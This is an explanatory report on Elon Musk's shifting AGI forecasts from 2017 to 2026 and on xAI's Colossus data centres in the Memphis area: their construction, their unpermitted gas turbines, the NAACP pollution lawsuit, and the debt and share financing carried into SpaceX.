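# Elon Musk's AGI forecasts and xAI's spending on Colossus

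## What has Elon Musk predicted about AGI, and how have his dates held up?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has predicted for years that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at any intellectual task, is close. In 2024 he expected it by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he thought it might come by the end of 2026, and in August 2026 he pointed to the end of 2027. Over the same period he built very large AI data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and raised very large sums to pay for them.

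The builder is xAI, the AI company Musk founded in March 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok. It has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are later names for the same business.

AGI forecasts are hard to prove wrong because there is no agreed test for AGI. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) quotes IBM's definition, which is AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". The Independent's *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI* gives nearly the same one. But "cognitive abilities" and "any task" are both very hard to define, and some people use AGI to mean a machine with self-awareness. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, rejects the term. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter*, quotes him calling it "a sci-fi marketing ploy" and arguing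 that AI will improve steadily, with no single moment at which it becomes AGI.

Musk typically uses "AGI" to mean technology smarter than the smartest human (Molla, 2026, *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*). That bar is higher than IBM's in one way, because it is set by the smartest person, but it is also vaguer, because "smarter" doesn't specify any tasks.

### The dates, from 2017 to 2026

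Musk's early forecasts varied widely. Mehta, in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, recalls that a 2017 study expecting AI to outperform humans at everything by 2060 drew a response from Musk that year, in which he guessed 2030 to 2040. In 2020 he told Maureen Dowd of the New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. The website Boys Who Cried AI, which tracks such predictions, lists that one under 2025 and marks it incorrect.

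In 2022 Musk pushed his AGI forecast back again, to 2029, in a tweet to Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder. In response, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, offered him a $500,000 bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), they argued that he had misled the public about how far the field still had to go.

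Musk's series of near-term AGI forecasts began in April 2024, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He gave two versions. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Tangermann quotes a looser version, "probably next year, within two years". The first version's deadline was 31 December 2025, and the second's was April 2026. The month after the interview, Logan Kilpatrick, head of product at Google AI Studio, asked Musk how long it would be until AGI, and Musk replied "Next year".

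In December 2025, Musk told xAI's staff that the company could reach AGI within the next couple of years and perhaps in 2026, according to a Business Insider report cited by Gizmodo. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and that he would say "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. His outer limit was therefore already the end of 2027, seven months before he made that date his main forecast.

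Musk's reply to a social media post in March 2026 doesn't fit this sequence well. GizChina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he agreed about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence. The article treats this as consistent with his 2026 estimate. But three years from March 2026 is 2029, so the two agree only if Musk meant surpassing humanity as a whole, for which he has named dates around 2030.

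Musk made the August forecast in a post on X on 31 August 2026, which *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design among the jobs the claim covers.

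Three weeks later, Musk loosened his date again. The AI researcher François Chollet had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. When Chollet returned to the idea in September 2026, Musk called the timeline "conservative" and said AI would beat all fields by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". As Mehta points out, this is a much stronger claim than Chollet's, which was that scientists would come to depend on computing.

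| Made | Where | Target | Date given | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Response to a study | AI outperforms humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | Open | Mehta |
| 2020 | New York Times interview | AI "vastly smarter" than humans | Under five years (by 2025) | Missed | Boys Who Cried AI |
| 2022 | Tweet to Jack Dorsey | AGI | 2029 | Open | Wadhwa and Marcus |
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed | Morris |
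| May 2024 | Reply to Logan Kilpatrick | AGI | "Next year" (2025) | Missed | Gizmodo |
| December 2025 | Remarks to xAI staff | AGI, built by xAI | Perhaps 2026, or within a couple of years | Open | Gizmodo |
| January 2026 | Davos | Smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, at latest 2027 | Open | World Economic Forum |
| March 2026 | Reply on social media | AI surpasses human intelligence | About three years (2029) | Open | GizChina |
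| 31 August 2026 | Post on X | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open | Marcus |
| September 2026 | Reply to François Chollet | AI beats all fields | End of 2027, at latest 2028 | Open | Mehta |

### One human, all humans, all digital work

News reports tend to treat these as a single prediction with a moving date, but Musk has been forecasting three different things.

In April 2024 and at Davos, Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human." This standard compares a machine with the most capable individual but doesn't specify on which tasks.

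"Smarter than all humans combined" is far more demanding, and Musk has always put it further off. In the Tangen interview in April 2024, he described it as AI "smarter than all humans working together who are also using computers", as Gizmodo quoted him at the time, and thought it was probably five years away. At Davos he said 2030 or 2031, "call it five years from now". Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that it would take five years. Between the April 2024 and July 2026 interviews, the predicted date therefore slipped 27 months, from spring 2029 to summer 2031, which is as much time as had passed.

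Musk's wording has also varied. According to Advanced Television's summary of the July interview, he predicted that AI *compute* (the computing capacity on which AI runs) would exceed the sum of human intelligence, and he also spoke of compute in part of the 2024 interview. Given some way to equate chips with brains, that is mostly a claim about how many chips the world installs, and it could come true in a year when no model learned to do anything new.

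The August 2026 target, "superhuman at anything digital", excludes physical work, so robots and laboratory work no longer count. It would be missed if good professionals still beat the machine at even one kind of computer work. That is stricter than "smarter than any one human", which a generous judge could apply to a model that still did badly at some ordinary office tasks.

### How fast the date recedes

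Musk's target date moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 in the about 29 months between the Tangen interview and the post of 31 August 2026. That is a delay of 24 months, or an average of about ten months per year.

Musk's forecast put AGI 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so the predicted wait shrank by five months in nearly two and a half years. At that rate it would reach zero around 2034, though two forecasts are too few for a reliable extrapolation.

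The comparison is rough, because the later target is worded differently and may be easier or harder. Other pairs of forecasts give different rates. The April 2024 and Davos forecasts use nearly the same wording, and Musk's preferred date slipped 12 months in the 21 months between them, or about seven months per year. His outer limit slipped faster, from April 2026 ("within two years") to the end of 2028 in his September reply to Chollet. That is a slip of almost 33 months in under 30, so the limit was further away in September than it had been in April 2024.

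Musk's predicted date for AGI moved from the 2030s to 2025 between 2017 and 2024, but it has not kept moving earlier since. Mehta's description of a timeline that keeps shrinking is therefore accurate only for that period. Musk's 2022 forecast of 2029 has held up best. If he had kept to it, he would have no missed AGI date after 2020 and would still have three years left.

### Testing the dates against AI in December 2026

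Musk's own later statements are the plainest evidence that his end-2025 forecast failed. In December 2025 he told his staff that AGI might come in 2026, and at Davos, three weeks after the deadline, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the new year. He would have said neither if he thought it had already happened. Boys Who Cried AI also counts his 2020 forecast, which was due in 2025 too, as a failure, because by then the best systems beat people on many narrow tests but did not surpass any single human across arbitrary tasks. If "smarter" meant only having more factual knowledge than any person, the end-2025 forecast would not have been a prediction, because chatbots already met that standard when Musk made it.

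The end-2026 date is a few weeks away. If it passes without AGI, Musk will have missed his preferred date but not the outer limit he gave at Davos, the end of 2027.

AI has advanced further in mathematics than almost anyone expected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. No single mathematician has had a comparable six months. One result from October 2026 was OpenAI's AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation tasks. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October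 2026).

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models ordinary professional tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

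Based on these results, someone who cares most about the hardest intellectual problems could argue that AI is close to Musk's target of "smarter than any one human," or has even reached it in one field. His "anything digital" target also requires AI to do Epoch's tasks, and 13 months remain.

### Marcus's case, and where it has weakened

Marcus has twice offered to bet against Musk's dates. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, he responded to the Tangen interview by offering a bet, which Gizmodo reported as $1 million. An investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising it to $10 million. Marcus would have won a bet on the 2025 date. He offered to bet $1 million again after the August 2026 post, and he says Musk responded to neither offer.

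In his September 2026 essay, he compares the April 2024 forecast with the new one and concludes that Musk "quietly" moved the date from 2025 to 2027. He sees this as part of a habit that includes a decade of missed self-driving dates, and suspects that the motive is share prices. He also complains that Musk sounds certain, using phrases such as "for sure". That complaint fits the August post, but it fits the earlier AGI forecasts less well because Musk qualified them with "my guess", "probably" and "might".

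Marcus also argues that AI models still make things up and that none can write novels or journalism worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. At the end of 2024 he gave the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage ten sample challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and some that only exceptional people could. He says AI has solved approximately zero of them. He adds that the economy has barely changed, citing productivity estimates from the San Francisco Federal Reserve. This is weak evidence against Musk's forecast, which is about what AI will be able to do. Productivity figures depend on how widely firms use AI, and adoption takes longer.

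Marcus published his essay on 2 September 2026, and events that autumn undercut its tone, though not its arithmetic. The Unique Games proof came five weeks later and would have badly surprised a reader who had concluded from the essay that AI was stuck well short of exceptional human ability. Other people's expectations have also been moving towards Musk's. Marcus himself quotes, as an example of hype, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman saying that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence and that he now thinks it may happen. Altman, like Musk, has a company to promote, so his statement is weak evidence, unlike the proof, which does not depend on anyone's word.

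Marcus has been right about the dates that have passed, but Musk has been closer to right about the direction and speed of AI progress. The end of 2027 is a far more reasonable guess in December 2026 than the end of 2025 was in April 2024. Musk's prediction will probably still fail as worded, because he used the word "anything".

### The field's progress and xAI's

Musk's best-known forecasts are about AI in general, so a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would fulfil them as well as one from xAI. He has made separate forecasts about his own companies. In March 2026, for instance, he said that Tesla would be one of the first companies to reach AGI, and probably the first to do so in a humanoid robot.

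xAI's hopes of reaching AGI rest on Grok 5, the next major version of its model. On 17 September 2025 Musk wrote that xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with it, adding that he had never thought so before. The Independent's headline turned this into a statement that Grok 5 *will* be AGI. But Musk put the odds at only 10% in October 2025, Molla reports, and he repeated that figure at an investment conference on 14 November, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By September 2026 he sounded surer. When a user on X asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, Musk answered that it would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). His short reply could mean that Grok 5 will be AGI or only that it will be the one to come close.

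xAI has not released Grok 5. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025) expected it by the end of 2025, and the plan then became the first quarter of 2026. In August 2026 the company's new flagship was Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In early December several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing.

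In September, Musk rated Grok 4.7 as roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 and thought that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable. On 10 November, when someone asked him whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it, perhaps after another two or three months. That would put the release in January or February 2027, about a year later than TechRadar expected. In April 2026, Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once at Colossus II, its second data centre project in the Memphis area. He said the two largest had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He has not said which of the seven will become Grok 5.

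## What did xAI build in Memphis, how fast, and at what scale?

xAI built two sites in the Memphis area to train Grok. Colossus, also called Colossus 1, fills a former Electrolux appliance factory in the city. Colossus II is several times larger and straddles the state line between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. Both are buildings full of GPUs, the type of chip, mostly made by Nvidia, on which companies train and run AI models. Musk has a much better record as a builder of these sites than as a forecaster of AGI, though he announced one large milestone about five months too early.

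### The first 100,000 GPUs

Suppliers told Musk that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months, so xAI looked for an empty building. In March 2024, after about a week, Musk chose a 785,000-square-foot factory in Memphis that Electrolux had closed in 2020.

Electricity was harder to get than floor space. The factory's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts, and 100,000 GPUs need well over 100 megawatts. xAI brought in generators and turbines that burned natural gas from a nearby main. The first generators arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the sites' power supply. The grid connection didn't reach 150 megawatts until November 2024, months after the first cluster started running.

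Patrick Kennedy of the technology site ServeTheHome toured the halls in 2024 and described the hardware in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024). Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the article. Each Supermicro rack holds 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs in eight servers. A pump unit at the bottom circulates liquid to cool the chips, and a radiator in the rear door removes the remaining heat. Because every rack removes its own heat, xAI could do without massive air handlers. The first 100,000 GPUs filled four halls of 25,000 each, with high-speed Ethernet connecting the racks.

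xAI also had to manage sudden swings in power demand. A large cluster's demand jumps and drops within milliseconds as GPUs process work, return results and wait for more. xAI put Tesla Megapack batteries between the power supply and the servers to absorb the swings, which made the installation more reliable.

xAI brought this first cluster online in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt "greenfield" data centre. Greenfield means starting from bare land, and xAI started with walls and a roof, so the comparison is generous. The result was still remarkable. By Epoch AI's tracking, Colossus became the world's largest AI data centre by computing power on 2 September 2024 and kept the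 record until the following June.

Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That figure often appears beside the 122 days. It leaves out the work on the building, power and cooling, so it covers only part of the time xAI took to build the supercomputer.

Accounts of when Colossus became operational range from July to September 2024. Counting 122 days from the March decision gives July, while counting 122 days back from Epoch's date of 2 September puts the start in early May. Some racks were probably training in July, and the full 100,000 GPUs were probably ready around September. This is consistent with Kennedy meeting people who were working on the installation in August.

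### Growth to a gigawatt

About three months after the first cluster came online, xAI announced that it had doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs. Epoch dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, so xAI may have announced it before all the new GPUs were working. By June 2025 the site had about 230,000 GPUs: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the similar H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s.

Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, put the site's power at about 300 megawatts. Dividing that by 230,000 GPUs gives 1.3 kilowatts each, or 1.4 if the count is nearer 220,000. Each GPU, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, therefore uses about as much electricity as an average American home. The real figure may be a little higher, because SpaceX's number for the first cluster, 130 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs, also works out at 1.3 kilowatts per GPU but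 seems to cover only the servers.

Newer chips need more power. SpaceX's figures for Colossus II imply 1.9 kilowatts per GB200 and 2 kilowatts per GB300, its successor. GPU counts therefore understate how much bigger the second project is.

xAI bought the first Colossus II building, a million-square-foot structure in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, in March 2025. It later added a warehouse and a former Duke Energy power plant site in Southaven. SpaceX says the first cluster there took 91 days and the second 64. The 91 days can't run from the first work on the site. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline built largely from satellite images, land clearing begins in late February 2025, and the gas turbines were still not fully connected on 8 September, more than six months later.

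Epoch AI bases its estimates on cooling equipment, which is large enough to see in satellite photographs. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that Epoch's researchers count the chillers and fans and work out how much computing hardware they could cool. The researchers then check the answer against permits and company disclosures. The estimates below are for IT power, meaning the power available to the computing hardware.

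| Date of estimate | The company's account of Colossus II | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First cluster: about 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | Musk announces 1 gigawatt | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Second cluster: 110,000 GB300s, a further 220 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Next phase: at least 220,000 more GB300s, over 400 MW | 946 MW |
| February 2027 | | 1,531 MW (projected) |

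Musk's January claim was wrong when he made it. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported at the time that Epoch AI had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the site. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and an error that large would raise its estimate of 239 megawatts only to about 335. Colossus II reached roughly a gigawatt by mid-June, about five months after Musk's claim. Most companies would have needed years to build it. His AGI dates have slipped by much more than five months, and satellite images can't be used to check progress towards AGI.

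SpaceX said in its prospectus, filed on 1 June 2026, that the two sites together have "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". The two finished clusters at Colossus II account for 430 megawatts of that and Colossus 1 for about 300, so the total is correct only if part of the next phase was already running. SpaceX also calls xAI the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The prospectus's glossary defines that term as infrastructure *designed* to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt, so a half-finished site can qualify.

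Since late 2024, xAI's stated goal has been a million GPUs. Colossus 1 has 230,000, and the Colossus II clusters listed in the prospectus bring the total to about 670,000, or two-thirds of the goal. If xAI fills its third building with the same kind of chip by February 2027, as Epoch projects, that total would rise to about 950,000. Cleanview estimates that Colossus II has roughly 550,000 GPUs, the same number Musk used in January, which would put the current total at 780,000. Measured by computing power, xAI has already passed its goal, since Epoch estimates that Colossus II alone is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. xAI now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic.

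That projection is less certain than the June estimate because the cooling Epoch expects by February would support about 1.4 gigawatts, and xAI would need mobile coolers to reach 1.5. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced a further expansion in late October 2026, with two more data centres at Southaven.

### Turbines without air permits

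xAI built this quickly because it didn't wait for the grid. At Colossus 1, its own gas turbines probably saved a few months, since 150 megawatts of grid power arrived in November 2024. They mattered far more at Colossus II, which had no utility power at all in May 2026. Cleanview contrasts xAI's four months with waits of more than five years for a connection in places such as Virginia.

US law normally requires a permit before anyone builds or runs a large source of air pollution. xAI ran its turbines in Memphis without one because they were portable. The Shelby County Health Department, the local regulator, said it regulated gas-burning generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, estimated that they emitted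 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, and neighbours told a county hearing about bad smells and chronic breathing problems. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. xAI removed the temporary turbines as grid power arrived, and Cleanview counted 12 turbines at the site in May 2026.

By then the company was doing the same thing in Southaven on a larger scale. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats turbines on trailers as mobile equipment, exempt from permits for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law counts these turbines as stationary because a trailer can't drive itself. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its rule to require permits for large gas turbines, even for temporary use. Nearly two weeks later, drone footage showed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven.

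The number of turbines in Southaven kept rising after the federal rule. xAI had 18 there in the summer of 2025 and 27 by the end of the year. Environmental groups believed there were 33 in April 2026, but the state regulator confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The number peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, which draws on court and state records.

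### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in a Mississippi federal court in April 2026. The NAACP pointed out in its complaint that xAI had already run unpermitted turbines near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

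Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported that by October the alleged totals had risen to more than 5,000 tons and 47 tons. The increase roughly matches the growth in the number of turbines. These are the plaintiffs' figures, and the earlier ones cover potential emissions, which may exceed actual emissions.

The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and fine xAI for each day of violation. In May it asked for an emergency injunction, saying members living nearby were losing sleep and spending less time in their gardens (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas*). xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines, which is strong evidence of how much the schedule depended on them.

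xAI's legal defence has several parts. It argues that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP has no right to sue under the Clean Air Act, and that private suits of this kind are unconstitutional because enforcement belongs to the executive branch. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the judge in support, citing about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

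The US Justice Department also sided with xAI in June, citing national security. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) quotes a statement that a government version of Grok "provides critical support" to the military and that American forces used it in attacks on Iran. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI made a similar argument to an appeals court in October.

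So far these arguments have failed. On 20 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the case alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Three days later the government filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection. On 30 October she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP may sue and that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but her ruling on the turbines removes much of the company's main defence.

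xAI has meanwhile agreed to give up the temporary turbines. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports a July agreement with the state regulator covering all of them. The company expects the job to take a year, and it had shut down 11 by the end of August.

Their replacements are 41 permanent turbines, which Mississippi permitted in March 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed, but the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The turbines would supply about 1.2 gigawatts. That is less than the 1.5 gigawatts Epoch expects the computers at Colossus II to need by early 2027, not counting cooling or the two new data centres. Musk has confirmed an order for five much larger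 turbines, with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan.

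## Who paid for it, and how did the mergers with X and SpaceX change the finances?

Private investors and lenders paid for xAI's data centres until February 2026, when SpaceX bought the company. Since then, SpaceX's shareholders have carried most of the risk. The deal was the second of two mergers between companies that Musk controlled. Together, the mergers moved about $12.5 billion of debt from his 2022 purchase of Twitter, now X, first into xAI and then into SpaceX.

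### Money from shareholders

xAI raised about $40 billion by selling shares in five rounds, Series A to E. The figures for those rounds come from SpaceX's prospectus. The last two rows are sales of SpaceX shares.

| Date | Shares sold | Raised | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | xAI Series A | $0.75 billion | $1.00 |
| 2024 | xAI Series B | $7.0 billion | $11.97 |
| December 2024 | xAI Series C | $6.0 billion | $21.65 |
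| Mid-2025 | xAI Series D | $6.4 billion | $36.56 |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | xAI Series E | $19.4 billion | $75.46 |
| March 2026 | SpaceX shares, to Tesla | $2.0 billion | $105 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX shares, to the public | $75 billion | $135 |

BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia Capital were among the investors in the December 2024 round. Musk's other companies also invested. SpaceX bought about $2 billion of the Series D shares months before it bought xAI itself. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to put $2 billion into Series E, but SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI before regulators had cleared the investment, so Tesla received SpaceX shares instead. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, xAI also bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla, mostly Megapack batteries.

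### Loans and GPU leases

xAI had taken out almost no loans by the end of 2024. In June 2025 it borrowed $5 billion at about 12.5%, a rate that lenders charge risky companies.

| Date | Borrowing | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, partly refinanced in 2025 | X's loans from the Twitter purchase | $12.5 billion | 9.8% and 12.4%, secured on nearly all of X's assets |
| June 2025 | xAI's loans and notes | $5 billion | About 12.5%, secured, due in 2030 |
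| October 2025 | First GPU lease from Valor | $7.0 billion in total payments | SpaceX now guarantees the payments |
| January 2026 | Second GPU lease from Valor | $6.6 billion in total payments | The same guarantee |
| March 2026 | SpaceX's bridge loan | $20 billion | 4.58%, unsecured, due in September 2027 |
| April 2026 | Third GPU lease from Valor | $6.6 billion in total payments | Five years, with the same guarantee |
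| June 2026 | SpaceX's first investment-grade bonds | Up to $25 billion sought | To refinance the bridge loan |
| November 2026 | GPU financing by Apollo and Goldman Sachs | About $44 billion | Leases start in the first half of 2027 |

In a GPU lease, a financing company raises money from investors and lenders, pays for the chips and rents them to the AI company for a fixed period. The rent repays the lenders with interest. xAI leases GPUs from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The three leases commit SpaceX to paying Valor $20.2 billion in total.

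SpaceX treats the first two leases as loans in its accounts because, under accounting rules, xAI never gave up the chips. For the second lease, SpaceX recorded a debt of $5.4 billion against payments of $6.6 billion. The difference of about $1.3 billion is the cost of the financing.

If the chips lose value faster than expected, SpaceX loses first, because it owes the same rent for hardware that earns less. Lenders to the leasing company lose money only if SpaceX stops paying and the chips then sell for less than the remaining debt. The leasing company's investors have less protection, because lenders are repaid first in a default. The investors may also be left with nearly worthless chips when a lease ends.

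xAI finances some of its power equipment in a similar way. In April 2025 one of its subsidiaries paid $86 million for 49.9% of Stateline Power, a joint venture with the energy company Solaris that rents generating equipment to the data centres. SpaceX has bought turbines outright as well, agreeing in April 2026 to pay about $2 billion for mobile gas turbines.

The November 2026 deal is more than twice the size of the three Valor leases combined. Udinmwen's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (2026) describes it as the biggest GPU financing in history. EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026) reports that the money will buy Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and that Apollo and Goldman Sachs enlarged the deal because of strong investor demand. 星島日報's *SpaceX發行320億債券* (2026) divides the total into bank loans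 and $32 billion of bonds with a relatively high yield.

Apollo and Goldman Sachs designed the deal to preserve SpaceX's investment-grade rating, which credit agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. The structure probably helps because the leasing company is responsible for repaying the bonds and SpaceX owes only rent. But SpaceX must pay that rent however much the chips earn, so it burdens the company's finances much as a loan would.

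### The merger with X

xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, paying entirely in shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt. X's owners therefore received about 29% of the merged company. Musk controlled both sides, so no independent buyer or seller tested either price.

Musk said he merged the two companies to combine their data, distribution and talent. X gives Grok a large audience and a stream of current posts to learn from. Critics saw the merger as a rescue of the investors who had backed Musk's purchase of Twitter.

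The prospectus gives the critics some support. SpaceX's accounts combine X and xAI in one AI segment, whose revenue fell from $3.0 billion in 2023 to $2.6 billion in 2024. Most of the 2024 revenue came from X. The $45 billion valuation of X was therefore at least 17 times its 2024 sales. It was also slightly more than the $44 billion Musk had paid for Twitter, even though the accounts show a $3.8 billion write-down of the Twitter brand in 2023.

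X's data and audience were useful to xAI, but it didn't need a merger to get them. Grok had been available on X since late 2023, and xAI could have kept paying for access without taking on X's debt. The rescue explanation accounts better for the price. The merger was a good deal for X's investors, because xAI's share price doubled between the Series D and Series E rounds.

### SpaceX takes on the debt

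SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk controlled both companies, as he had in the merger with X. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares, valuing each xAI share at $75.46, the Series E price. Employees could take cash instead, and SpaceX paid out $2.9 billion.

The purchase turned a profitable company into a loss-making one. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses had a combined operating profit of $3.8 billion in 2025, but the AI segment lost $6.4 billion, which left the group with a loss of $2.6 billion.

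SpaceX also took on nearly all of its debt through the purchase. At the end of 2025, the combined group owed $22 billion in loans and notes, not counting ordinary finance leases, and all but about $55 million of that came from X and xAI. The extra debt breached the limits on SpaceX's own credit line, immediately putting the company in technical default. The banks waived the default on 2 March.

On the same day, SpaceX paid off the expensive debt with a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it arranges permanent financing. Repayment cost $18.9 billion, including $1.2 billion in penalties for paying early. Only about $5 billion of the repaid debt was xAI's own borrowing. The other $12.5 billion dated from the Twitter purchase and had not paid for any data centres.

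The old debt cost roughly 11.5% a year, or about $2 billion in interest. The bridge loan's 4.58% rate cut that to about $0.9 billion, so the savings would cover the penalties in about a year. The AI business was no safer than before the merger a month earlier, but lenders accepted a lower rate because SpaceX itself now owed the money, and the loan agreement barred it from selling off Starlink, its profitable satellite internet business.

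In June SpaceX set out to replace the bridge loan with bonds, and investors placed $89 billion of orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*). *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (Dina, 2026) describes the purpose as paying for AI data centres. That is also fair, because repaying the bridge loan with bonds left SpaceX free to spend more of the cash from its share sale on data centres.

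### The share sale and the new shareholders

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, selling shares at $135 each. The sale raised $75 billion and valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, so the buyers got about 4% of the company. They got little say over its spending, because Musk held 85% of the votes before the sale.

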